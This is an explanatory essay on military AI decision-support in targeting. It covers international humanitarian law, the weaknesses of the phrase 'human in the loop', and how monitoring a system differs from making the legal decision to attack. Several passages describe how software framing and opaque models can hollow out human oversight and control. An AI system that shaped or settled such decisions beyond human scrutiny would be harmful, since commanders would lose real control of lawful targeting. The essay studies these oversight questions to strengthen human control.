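# Human Judgement and Meaningful Human Control in the Legal Review of Military AI Decision Support

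## What military decision-support systems do and where the law needs a human decision

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations for a military decision but does not itself apply force. Armed forces use such software to plan maintenance and supply, run war games and, most contentiously, choose what and whom to attack. That last use concerns lawyers because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Those people increasingly work from material that software has gathered, sorted and ranked.

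### What goes in and what comes out

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers relied heavily on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always produces the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. An officer can redo the range calculation on paper, but nobody can do that for a pattern that a neural network has drawn from millions of phone records.

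The data includes satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations, biometric records and social media posts, far more than analysts can go through. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage with computer vision, which analysts had until then done by eye. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that the footage from the Middle East alone exceeded four million hours by 2019.

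A decision-support system's output may describe, predict or prescribe, and one product can do all three. Fused intelligence, a single picture assembled from many sources, is mostly description. The US software company Palantir says its product MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data, follows vehicles and buildings, and alerts users when the data meet conditions they have set. Wood and colleagues relay this account with some caution.

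A target nomination goes further by proposing that a particular person or object be considered for attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes how a tool can generate one by comparing a person's daily movements and habits with those of people already under suspicion. Journalists have reported systems of this sort in Gaza. Other tools propose courses of action. For example, one US start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, that helps a planner choose a munition.

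Estimates of civilian harm are predictions, and commentators disagree about whether AI will improve them. Some expect it to, for instance by mapping the power and water networks around a target. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) are doubtful. They argue that developers rarely build safeguards for such estimates into their systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible.

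Wood and colleagues think nominations are more worrying than intelligence processing, because they let people hand over the choice of who might die, while a translation or a labelled image leaves that choice mostly with people. They concede that both kinds of tool can make the same mistakes. A tool's use can also shift from one kind to the other. Maven began as a video-analysis tool, and Assaad and Dorsey note that its operators later began using it for targeting after experimenting with it.

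### Where advice ends and a weapon begins

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. People still make decisions about such a weapon, but in advance and in general terms, such as which types of target it may attack. The weapon then applies those terms to particular objects. With decision support, the user makes the decision about each particular object.

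According to Blanchard and Bruun, a weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same error does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is therefore the safeguard, at least in principle, but how much protection they provide depends on whether they can notice the error.

A single system can fall into both categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Some experimental programmes also connect decision-support software to fire control, so that the software points a weapon at the target for the user. A lawyer has to ask how the unit has configured a system and what it connects to, because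 the product's name does not show which kind of system it is.

### The targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) both divide targeting into six phases, under slightly different names. The phases overlap and repeat, and staffs can use software in every one of them.

| Phase (US names) | What people do | What a tool can supply |
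|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits, and decides who else may approve targets | War-gaming and forecasts of enemy behaviour (so far more hope than practice) |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts study the enemy's forces and networks, propose targets and check that attacking them would be lawful | Fused intelligence, target nominations, rankings |
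| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate unwanted damage | Estimates of civilian harm, suggested munitions |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves a prioritised list, and subordinate commands assign forces | Comparison of options, allocation of aircraft and weapons |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan in detail and carry out the attack | Location and tracking, live updates, proposed courses of action |
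| 6. Combat assessment | Staff judge what the attack achieved | Damage assessments, material for after-action reports |

The status of a proposed target changes as it moves through the stages in this table. In phase 2 of the NATO procedure, the target goes to a validation board. The joint task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources behind it are accurate and credible. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how or when to attack it. Hospitals, places of worship and other protected entities belong on a no-strike list. In phase 4 the commander approves the joint prioritised target list,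 which is a formal order to engage, so a target first proposed by software may by then have become an instruction to a squadron that several officials have approved.

This process suits targets that the staff know about beforehand, and doctrine calls it deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become reachable, too late for the current round of planning, usually within the present 24 hours. Staff carry it out within phase 5 in six steps: find (detect something), fix (establish its position), track (follow it), target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage (attack) and assess (check the result). NATO adds "exploit" before "assess". Some targets involve both processes, because planners prepare the attack in advance and then wait for the target, such as a mobile missile launcher, to appear.

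The legal threshold for an attack stays the same when there is less time to decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of rigour for a dynamic target. They accept that its file may be less detailed, but there must still be enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Work that might have occupied several teams for weeks now falls to a few people in an operations room. If one screen shows them the target's identification, its position and the estimate of civilian harm together, they have strong reason to rely on it and little time to check what that information is based on.

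### The rules on attack and the people they bind

Three rules govern the decision to attack. Their main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which regulates each attack and also requires states to review new weapons (Article 36).

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, denied in a reservation to the NATO doctrine that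 customary law contains any such presumption, though a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual moved towards one. The disagreement matters for software that expresses doubt as a percentage, because someone has to decide the legal meaning of a score such as 70.

The rule of proportionality prohibits any attack that the attacker should expect to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. A tool may estimate the expected harm in numbers, but the military advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and a casualty estimate alone cannot show whether the harm is excessive relative to that advantage.

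Precautions are the practical steps that put the other two rules into effect. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on humanitarian law, notes that the duty is also Rule 15 in the Red Cross study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

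The wording of these duties shows whom they bind. Article 48, on distinction, addresses "the Parties to the conflict". Article 57 makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for verification, the choice of means and not launching a disproportionate attack. It does not specify who must call an attack off. The phrase "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" most naturally covers anyone able to stop it, including the pilot. A roundtable paper from IIHL (2021), the humanitarian law institute at Sanremo, supports that reading. It holds that the duty to take precautions usually lasts until the attack, and sometimes through it, and binds whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the paper finds no basis for that in the text. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*,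 an entry in a legal handbook from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, cautions that the standard varies from one precaution to the next, so what each person owes still differs.

The duty to verify applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. On an ordinary reading of "plan", an analyst who accepts a target nomination in phase 2 is planning an attack, and so already has that duty well before any aircraft takes off.

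Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires only an analysis, which a machine could perform if it did so as well as a person. The text never mentions human judgement, which supports their reading. However, "refrain from deciding" is an odd instruction to give to something that cannot answer for its decisions, and Blanchard and Bruun find that states agree responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The disagreement matters less for decision support than for autonomous weapons because a person does make the decision, but it is unclear how much of the analysis that person carried out.

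Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available "when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level" on applying the Protocol and on teaching it to the troops. The commander still makes the decision. In American practice, the staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement whenever staff recommend targets or commanders decide on them. In NATO practice, legal advisers also work with the targeting staff during phase 2. An adviser who sees only a tool's summary can test the legal reasoning in the file, but needs access to the underlying information to test the facts.

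### How a tool that never fires shapes the decision

In a hypothetical case, a three-storey building at the edge of a town has a bakery on the ground floor. Enemy officers come for bread, vans bring flour at night, and the nine people on the night shift leave their phones at home. A system nominates the building as a command post because the officers' phones keep appearing there and drone video shows the vans arriving. The screen displays a confidence of 87 per cent and an expected two civilians inside after midnight, an estimate that omits the night shift because they don't have their phones with them. The commander reads the file, judges the advantage large and the likely harm small, and orders a strike for two in the morning.

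The software had no connection to any weapon, and a human made the decision. Yet the label "command post" had settled the question of distinction before the commander considered it, and the figure of two went straight into the weighing of harm against advantage. The nomination had also drawn surveillance to the building, and everyone who then watched the vans saw them as military traffic. Wood and colleagues point to such framing effects, in which the way a system presents a recommendation can dispose people to accept it even when the decision formally remains entirely theirs. But better software might have spotted the bakery that tired analysts missed, and Assaad and Dorsey accept that AI under proper constraints could spare civilians.

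The law does not prohibit commanders from relying on decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to inform the judgements required by the rules on attack, and wide acceptance that this reliance has limits. Where those limits lie is still disputed, as part of the debate over "meaningful human control". Commanders have always acted on reports from scouts and analysts that they could not fully check, so reliance alone does not make a decision someone else's. But commanders must do more than sign off on a decision to make it their own, which leaves the question of what else they must do.

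## Why "a human in the loop" does not answer the legal question

To reassure people about military AI, officials and suppliers often say that there is a "human in the loop". The phrase loosely describes any arrangement in which a person takes part in, or approves, a decision made with a machine. The rules on attack require more, and a person can be in the loop without verifying the target or weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

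### From autopilots to official assurances

The phrase comes from control engineering. In a control loop, a system measures the result of its action and corrects it, as a thermostat does with a heater. *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Pedelty, 1965), written for NASA, divided control systems into those that ran without a person and those "containing a human in the loop". Engineers kept people in the loop for their "judgment, decision-making and adaptation", which machines could not yet supply.

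Pedelty described automation as three repeated steps: engineers got a system working with a human in the loop, established what the human did, and designed machinery to do the same. If the machinery was precise and reliable enough, they could remove the human. Otherwise, the human stayed but had less tedious work. An autopilot, for example, kept an aircraft steady while the pilot watched for other aircraft and bad weather. In 1965, a human in the loop was a sign that engineers had not finished automating the system, and nobody presented it as a safeguard.

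Officials later treated "a human in the loop" as a requirement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), in which a US Army lawyer argues for dropping the phrase, collects examples. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". But in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, had already told the Senate that the United States had to move to a "human on the loop" to keep up with events. By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

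DiNapoli takes his definitions from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons:

- **In the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- **On the loop:** the weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

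A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only if the person acts, while one with a human "on the loop" fires unless the person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "in," "on" and "out of the loop" to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

All of this vocabulary is about weapons. A decision-support system that only advises has a person in the loop by definition, however little that person understands or checks. A lawyer therefore can't use the presence of a human in the loop to tell a good arrangement from a bad one.

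The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not mention a loop. Yet Human Rights Watch (2013) reported that the directive required a human to be "in-the-loop". In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force against people, which the Washington think tank CSIS later corrected in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, still describes the directive as mandating human involvement in every engagement by an AI-based system. Someone who reads the directive this way will check that a person is present, when the directive is concerned with that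 person's judgement.

### Where the loop begins and ends

One of DiNapoli's four objections to the phrase "a human in the loop" is that nobody can say where the loop begins and ends. He uses the example of adaptive cruise control, where the driver sets a speed and the car slows by itself behind a lorry. The same driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including steering and the choice to switch the system on, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only the control of speed and distance.

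Joseph Chapa, a US defence official, made the same point in the magazine Providence in 2024, using the example of a missile. A fighter pilot using the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop only for the decision to attack.

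The choice of boundary can affect whom the law regulates. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that the Red Cross asked states to focus on "autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets". That boundary leaves out the people who build, train and use target-recommendation software, although their work can also get people killed.

This objection is correct, but the remedy is to name the decision that the human was in the loop for. In the case of the bakery that a system nominated as a command post, the commander was in the loop for the order to strike, but nobody was in the loop when the software singled out that building from the others in its data. DiNapoli expects naming the decision to get harder as general-purpose tools replace specialised ones, and he is probably right. An officer might use one language model in one sitting to summarise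 intercepts, pick out a building and draft the legal paragraph of the target file.

### How little involvement is enough to count

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "a human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. It covers both someone who understands the system and someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. His main example is the Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, a rapid-firing gun that protects bases from incoming shells. It is the land version of the US Navy's Phalanx, and the US Army first deployed it in Iraq in 2005. The Army describes an exercise in which a four-second burst of 300 rounds destroyed a mortar round in the air.

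Accounts of the U.S. Army's C-RAM gun differ on whether its operator is in, on or out of the loop. The Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes "a human operator certifying the target", which sounds like a human in the loop. The military writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, says that the operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few are willing to overrule the machine. That description fits a human on the loop. DiNapoli adds that some critics would call the operator out of the loop, because such brief supervision makes no difference.

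C-RAM is weaker evidence about legal judgement than it looks. Nobody has to wonder whether a mortar shell in flight is a lawful target. The main danger to civilians is falling fragments, and commanders can deal with much of that beforehand, when they decide where to put the gun and in which directions it may fire. Half a second may be enough for the operator's remaining checks, but an analyst who had half a second to decide whether a house was a command post could not make any legal judgement. The objection succeeds because "human in the loop" describes both cases equally well.

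People in the loop can make a great difference when they have the means to intervene. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Leins and Kaspersen describe Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. By their account, he had 30 minutes, understood the machine's limits and had the power to override it. Tesla drivers had none of these advantages when the car's software handed control back to them less than a second before a crash. American regulators found that this had happened sixteen times, according to Crootof and colleagues.

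Lawmakers can set a minimum standard for human review in the rule itself. Colorado requires "meaningful human review" of certain government decisions that use facial recognition, and defines it as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. DiNapoli would likewise replace "a human in the loop" with a standard of meaningful human control. In both cases, the legal requirement comes mostly from the added conditions, not from the presence of a human "in the loop".

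### Choices that come before the tool's use

DiNapoli also objects that people who talk about the loop tend to overlook design and testing. Some definitions leave those stages out on purpose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), for example, expressly excludes human input during training and development.

DiNapoli uses the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. In its first report, the Navy blamed the collision on the crew's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship's touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. The system was in a backup mode that allowed one steering station to take control from another without approval from anyone at the other station. Control moved to a different station by accident, and the crew lost track of who was steering.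 Investigators who looked only at the people on the bridge would have missed the reason for their confusion.

Targeting tools are very different from a ship's steering system, but their designers also make choices that users cannot see. An engineer picks the training data and sets the score above which a building appears on the target list. A designer decides whether the screen shows the evidence or only the score. Annett and Giordano share Wood and colleagues' concern about such framing. An analyst can reject a nominated target, but will struggle to notice an innocent explanation that the screen leaves out.

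The phrase "a human in the loop" is more useful if the loop excludes the tool's designers and the design is examined separately, before anyone relies on the tool in an attack. In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, which DiNapoli cites, James Baker argues that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. By that definition, every weapon ever made has a human in the loop, even a landmine, so the phrase would not rule out any weapon.

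### Starting from the machine

Finally, DiNapoli objects, as Chapa does, that "a human in the loop" describes people by their position relative to a machine. To Chapa, this suggests that the machine already has a task and that someone must now find a place for the human. He would instead define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can help.

This is the weakest of the four as a point about language, because a staff can say "in the loop" and still give the commander a full file and a day to read it. DiNapoli's argument that war is inherently human is also unlikely to persuade anyone who expects machines to kill fewer civilians.

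It is much better as advice on how to design a tool. Pedelty's three steps show that when engineers start with the machine, the human is left with whatever they have not managed to automate. A team that builds a targeting tool this way will eventually ask where to put the "approve" button. If the team starts instead from the precautions in Article 57, it will list what the commander has to verify and weigh, and what would be a reason to stop, before it looks for software to help.

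Pedelty also reported that engineers struggled to get an exact description of what a pilot did. Describing exactly how a commander weighs civilian lives against military advantage would be even harder. Without a written description of what the human contributes, no one can check whether the human still contributes it once the software is in use.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons lawmakers might put a person into an automated decision. Their examples are mostly civilian, so the right-hand column below gives targeting equivalents.

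| Role | Purpose | Possible form in a targeting staff |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right factual errors, bias, or results that don't fit the circumstances | An analyst notices that the "command post" sells bread |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | An operator stops using the tool when its data feed breaks |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An officer records why the building was a military objective |
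| Dignitary | Respect the people whom the decision affects | A person considers whether this individual may be killed |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A named commander signs for the strike |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Someone fills in an approval box because the form has one |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A second signature delays every strike |
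| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A post survives because the service wants to keep it |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | An operator types in the queries and briefs the answers |

One person can fill several of these roles at once, and each role has its own requirements. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone meant to give reasons must know how the system reached its output, but does not need the power to change it. A stand-in only has to be present, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

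The roles can also conflict. A commander who bought the software for speed will not welcome an analyst whose job is to slow it down. People defending a warm-body post often present it as corrective, because catching errors is a better argument for the post than protecting their jobs.

A reviewer therefore has to ask which role a unit means, because official statements do not keep the roles distinct. Kathleen Hicks, as US deputy defence secretary, promised accountability when she said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes her and then describes US policy as keeping a "human in the loop" for lethal decisions. But a commander can be accountable for a strike without having examined the target, and the duty to verify requires that examination.

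None of the nine roles quite matches a person's role under the law of armed conflict, which is to apply the rules on attack to the facts and decide whether to go ahead. The list gives reasons for adding a person to an algorithm's decision, so it too starts from the machine. The nearest match is an accountable person who, as Crootof and colleagues put it, has "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision".

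### Approving a target profile

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, thinks that many human approvals only appear to be legal assessments. She wrote *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* in April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons. She worried that drawing the line at full autonomy implied that human authorisation was a sufficient safeguard.

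Villar starts from the rule that a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so, which means that someone has to look at what that person is doing at the time. A machine-learning tool instead picks out features it has found to be relevant, which may have no legal significance, and correlates them into a target profile. The operator receives the finished profile to approve, without the context needed to interpret the data. She concludes that approving it is not the assessment the law requires, and that the human's presence mainly makes the system look legitimate. She exempts tools that only display information and leave people to determine which targets are lawful.

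Much of this rests on her premise that AI "does not infer contextual information". That is true of software that compares phone movements with a template, but not of current language models, which armed forces already use. Gupta (2026) reports in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and that the company describes it as extensively deployed for analysis and operations. Given the reports on the supposed command post, such a model can suggest that the vans are carrying flour and that the officers come to buy bread. It may even point out that bakers work at night, which nobody in that case had thought of. Like an analyst, it can still be wrong, and it can't recover a fact that no source recorded or implied.

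Villar's conclusion should rest on whether the person approving the profile can examine the reasons for it and has a real chance to reject it. On that basis, the conclusion applies to fewer cases. A commander can at least question a scout or an analyst about a report. If the user can open the underlying video, ask the model for other explanations and send the file back, approval may well be part of a genuine legal assessment. If the user sees only a name, a score and a button, Villar is right. This holds even for a more capable model, which would make fewer mistakes but would not help the user find those that remained.

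In deliberate targeting, the validation board should reject a bare profile, so Villar's criticism applies with more force to dynamic targeting. But her exemption for tools that only display information is too generous. A map of phone locations proposes no targets, but it leaves out everyone who is not carrying a phone.

### What the phrase is good for, and what to ask instead

The phrase "a human in the loop" does rule some things out. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, a weapon that fires without a human command has no human in the loop, so a unit that has promised to keep a human in the loop cannot switch its Patriot missiles to auto-fire. Soldiers, legislators and voters understand this requirement at once, unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment".

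Human review can also reduce errors even when the reviewer performs badly. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. When the system worked alone, 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewed them, 44 per cent were wrong, which is still terrible. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the review may not account for the whole improvement.

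The phrase is most useful in US nuclear policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human. The review's wording avoids the problem of where to draw the loop because it names the decision and the person who makes it. It also covers the actions that inform the decision, including decision support. However, it does not specify how well anyone must understand a warning on a screen.

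Targeting staffs make far more decisions than a president does about nuclear weapons, and many more people have a hand in them. A reviewer who hears that a targeting tool has a human in the loop should ask:

- **Which decision does the claim refer to?** It might be adding a building to a list, approving the list or ordering the strike.
- **What has the software already settled by then?** It may have discarded other explanations, ranked the targets or attached a label such as "command post".
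- **What is this person there to do?** "To catch errors" and "to take responsibility" call for different powers and different evidence.
- **Which rules on attack does this person apply?** If the answer is only proportionality, somebody else must have dealt with distinction, and the reviewer needs to know who.
- **What can the person see apart from the tool's output, and how much time is there to look at it?**
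- **What happens if the person says no, or does nothing?** If the target comes back an hour later with a higher score, the refusal didn't count for much.
- **Who chose the data, the thresholds and the layout of the screen, and who may change them?** An update can alter what the user sees while the procedure on paper stays the same.

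## Monitoring how a system works and making the legal decision are different jobs

A unit may give the person overseeing a targeting tool a monitoring role, a deciding role, or both. Someone in the monitoring role checks whether a system is working as designed and stops or corrects it when it is not. Someone in the deciding role determines whether a particular attack is lawful and should go ahead. The two roles differ in four ways.

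| | Monitoring role | Deciding role |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system working as designed, in conditions like those of its tests? | Is this attack, on these facts, lawful, and should it go ahead? |
| Information | Test results, error rates, logs, the age and state of the data feeds, reports of past failures | Evidence about the target and the people near it, the advantage the commander expects, other ways of gaining it |
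| Skill | Engineering, statistics, knowledge of how this kind of system fails | Knowledge of the rules on attack, military experience, practice in weighing evidence |
| Action | Correct, restrict or switch off the system, and warn its users | Approve, refuse, postpone or change the attack, or ask for more information |

When a system nominated the bakery as a command post, a monitor could have found no fault in the software, because it counted the phones in the building correctly. A good monitor would warn users that the software misses people without phones, but someone would still have to look at this building and ask who works there at night.

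The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* ("Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.) She writes that people who oversee AI agents would be trained to check that the agents perform as expected. They would judge evidence about performance, not the content of the agents' decisions.

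*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general theory of control that also fits this distinction. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It separates whoever sets the goals from the system used to reach them, and points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If a targeting tool fails, a commander can still control the decision to attack by setting the tool aside. But a commander who accepts everything the tool proposes can lose control of that decision even when the tool works perfectly.

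DiNapoli comes close to treating the roles as interchangeable. He describes designing and testing a system, operating it and supervising it as "codependent" ways of controlling it, and argues that less human involvement in one requires more in another. This makes sense for a system's general behaviour, since a drone that has done well in long trials may need less watching. It doesn't apply to the legality of a particular attack, because earlier testing can't establish who is in a building at the time of the attack.

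### Four days in one brigade

Suppose a brigade uses a tool that searches drone video for lorries carrying ammunition. A technician monitors the tool, and the brigade commander decides on attacks.

On Monday the technician and the commander both do their jobs well. A dust storm blurs the video, so the technician compares the tool's output with patrol reports and finds three times the usual number of mistakes. He tells the staff to distrust any score since noon. An hour later the tool gives a lorry a score of 91. The commander asks for another source, and a patrol sees soldiers loading shells onto the lorry. The road is empty, so the commander orders a strike with a small missile. It also kills a hitchhiker asleep in the cab, whose presence nobody could have expected. The attack is still lawful, because the rule of proportionality concerns the harm an attacker should expect.

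On Tuesday the technician monitors the tool well, but the commander makes a bad legal judgement. The air has cleared, and the technician confirms that the tool is performing as well as it did in its trials. The tool correctly identifies an ammunition lorry parked beside a crowded market. The commander hears that the tool is reliable and orders a strike without asking who is nearby. The tool only finds lorries, so its accuracy has no bearing on whether destroying one justifies killing forty shoppers.

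On Wednesday the reverse happens. An update has switched the tool to last month's video, and the technician has not noticed. The tool flags a lorry in a farmyard. The commander asks for the footage, sees wheat standing in a field that farmers cut two weeks ago, and refuses the target. That refusal protects the farm, but it does not repair the tool, which three other brigades are also using. The commander also had some luck, because old video of a paved yard would have looked current, and a careful officer might then have approved an attack on a family's lorry.

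By Thursday the supplier has withdrawn the update, though nobody in the brigade knows there was a fault. The technician is on leave without a replacement. The commander approves twelve lorries as targets in four minutes and opens none of the files. All twelve turn out to be carrying ammunition on empty roads. Nobody does either job, and the commander breaches the duty to verify for each of the twelve lorries, but anyone who looked only at the results would rate Thursday above Monday.

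The technician could not have prevented Tuesday's strike by monitoring the tool better, and the commander had no reliable way to discover Wednesday's fault, because a commander sees one file at a time and a single bad nomination may just be an ordinary error. The commander can still help the technician by refusing bad nominations, which gives the technician evidence if somebody records the reasons. The technician can in turn warn the commander which sources need a second look.

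### Whether opaque systems make oversight an illusion

A more basic objection is that people can't oversee what they don't understand. Maoz (2026), a cognitive neuroscientist, makes this case in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of an April essay for MIT Technology Review. He argues that human intervention in an AI-driven war is an illusion because nobody fully understands the inner workings of AI. *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, describes his central idea as an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the attack. Maoz wants far more research into how these systems work internally, including work that borrows from the study of human intentions.

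In a hypothetical case, a commander asks which bridge to destroy to delay an enemy column the longest. The system proposes one and predicts a delay of nine hours. Destroying the bridge would strand several thousand refugees on the road the column needs, and they would cause most of the delay. The screen shows only the bridge and the nine hours, so the commander approves the plan without knowing how it is supposed to work.

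One reply is that people safely use many things they don't understand. DiNapoli points out that a mortar crew needs training but no Newtonian physics. *Measure What the Machine Does* makes the same argument about a naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile. She has to know what the missile can do and how it fails, but not how its guidance algorithm works.

This is right about tools that carry out a choice somebody has already made. The physics of a mortar shell has no bearing on whether the building it hits is a command post. But a tool that nominates targets supplies part of the reason for thinking that the building is a command post, and the strength of that reason depends on how the tool produced the nomination. DiNapoli's argument also depends on developers understanding the tool. He writes that the Pentagon would hesitate to issue a mortar that its own developers did not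 understand. In a footnote, he accepts that an analyst who gets a target list from an AI platform has only the illusion of control if the developers don't understand how the platform produces its output. Developers of large neural networks have at best a partial understanding of this, so the mortar comparison on its own does not refute Maoz's argument.

DiNapoli responds that understanding can come from observation. Johannes Kepler used empirical research to work out how the planets move more than fifty years before Isaac Newton published an explanation. By the same reasoning, engineers who have tested a system thoroughly can rely on the regularities they find even if they cannot explain them. *Measure What the Machine Does* builds on this idea with a proposal to divide targeting software into small components, publish the error rate of each, and allow a component into use only if it does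 better than the existing human process at the same task.

The essay's main example is the American strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. A preliminary US investigation blamed outdated intelligence. The essay proposes a component dedicated solely to flagging reference data older than a target's last confirmed status, which might well have caught the error. But the essay also assumes that an AI model helped select the school, which nobody has established. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, treats the role of Palantir's Maven Smart System as an open question, though he reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation.

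A monitor needs tested regularities, and these are reliable as long as the conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test. War makes that hard to ensure, partly because an enemy who knows he is being watched can change his behaviour. In a 2024 post on decision-support systems for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Zhou and Greipl note that enemies try to deceive each other and that representative data is hard to find.

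Test results also describe a group of cases, while the commander has to decide about one. Suppose a tool recognises 95 of every 100 command posts and wrongly flags 1 in every 100 other buildings. In a town with 20 command posts among 10,000 buildings, it will flag 19 of the command posts and about 100 other buildings. Only about one in six flagged buildings is a command post, even though the tool did very well in testing. The commander needs some fact about the particular building under consideration that distinguishes it from those flagged by mistake.

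A tool's good record still deserves weight. If a tool identifies vehicles better than the staff do, a commander who ignores it will probably kill more civilians, and using it may be one of the feasible precautions that the law requires. But proportionality judgements often have no agreed right answer to test a tool against. A benchmark could usefully measure how often a model agrees with a panel of military lawyers about whether harm is excessive, but it would not establish whether the lawyers are right or whether the next case resembles the ones they judged.

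DiNapoli's third comparison is with a conductor, who can keep an orchestra together without playing every instrument. He uses it to answer Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who had argued in Foreign Affairs that people will lack the time and mental capacity to assess battlefield data independently of the machine. The reply partly succeeds, because commanders have never repeated all of their analysts' work, and control does not require them to.

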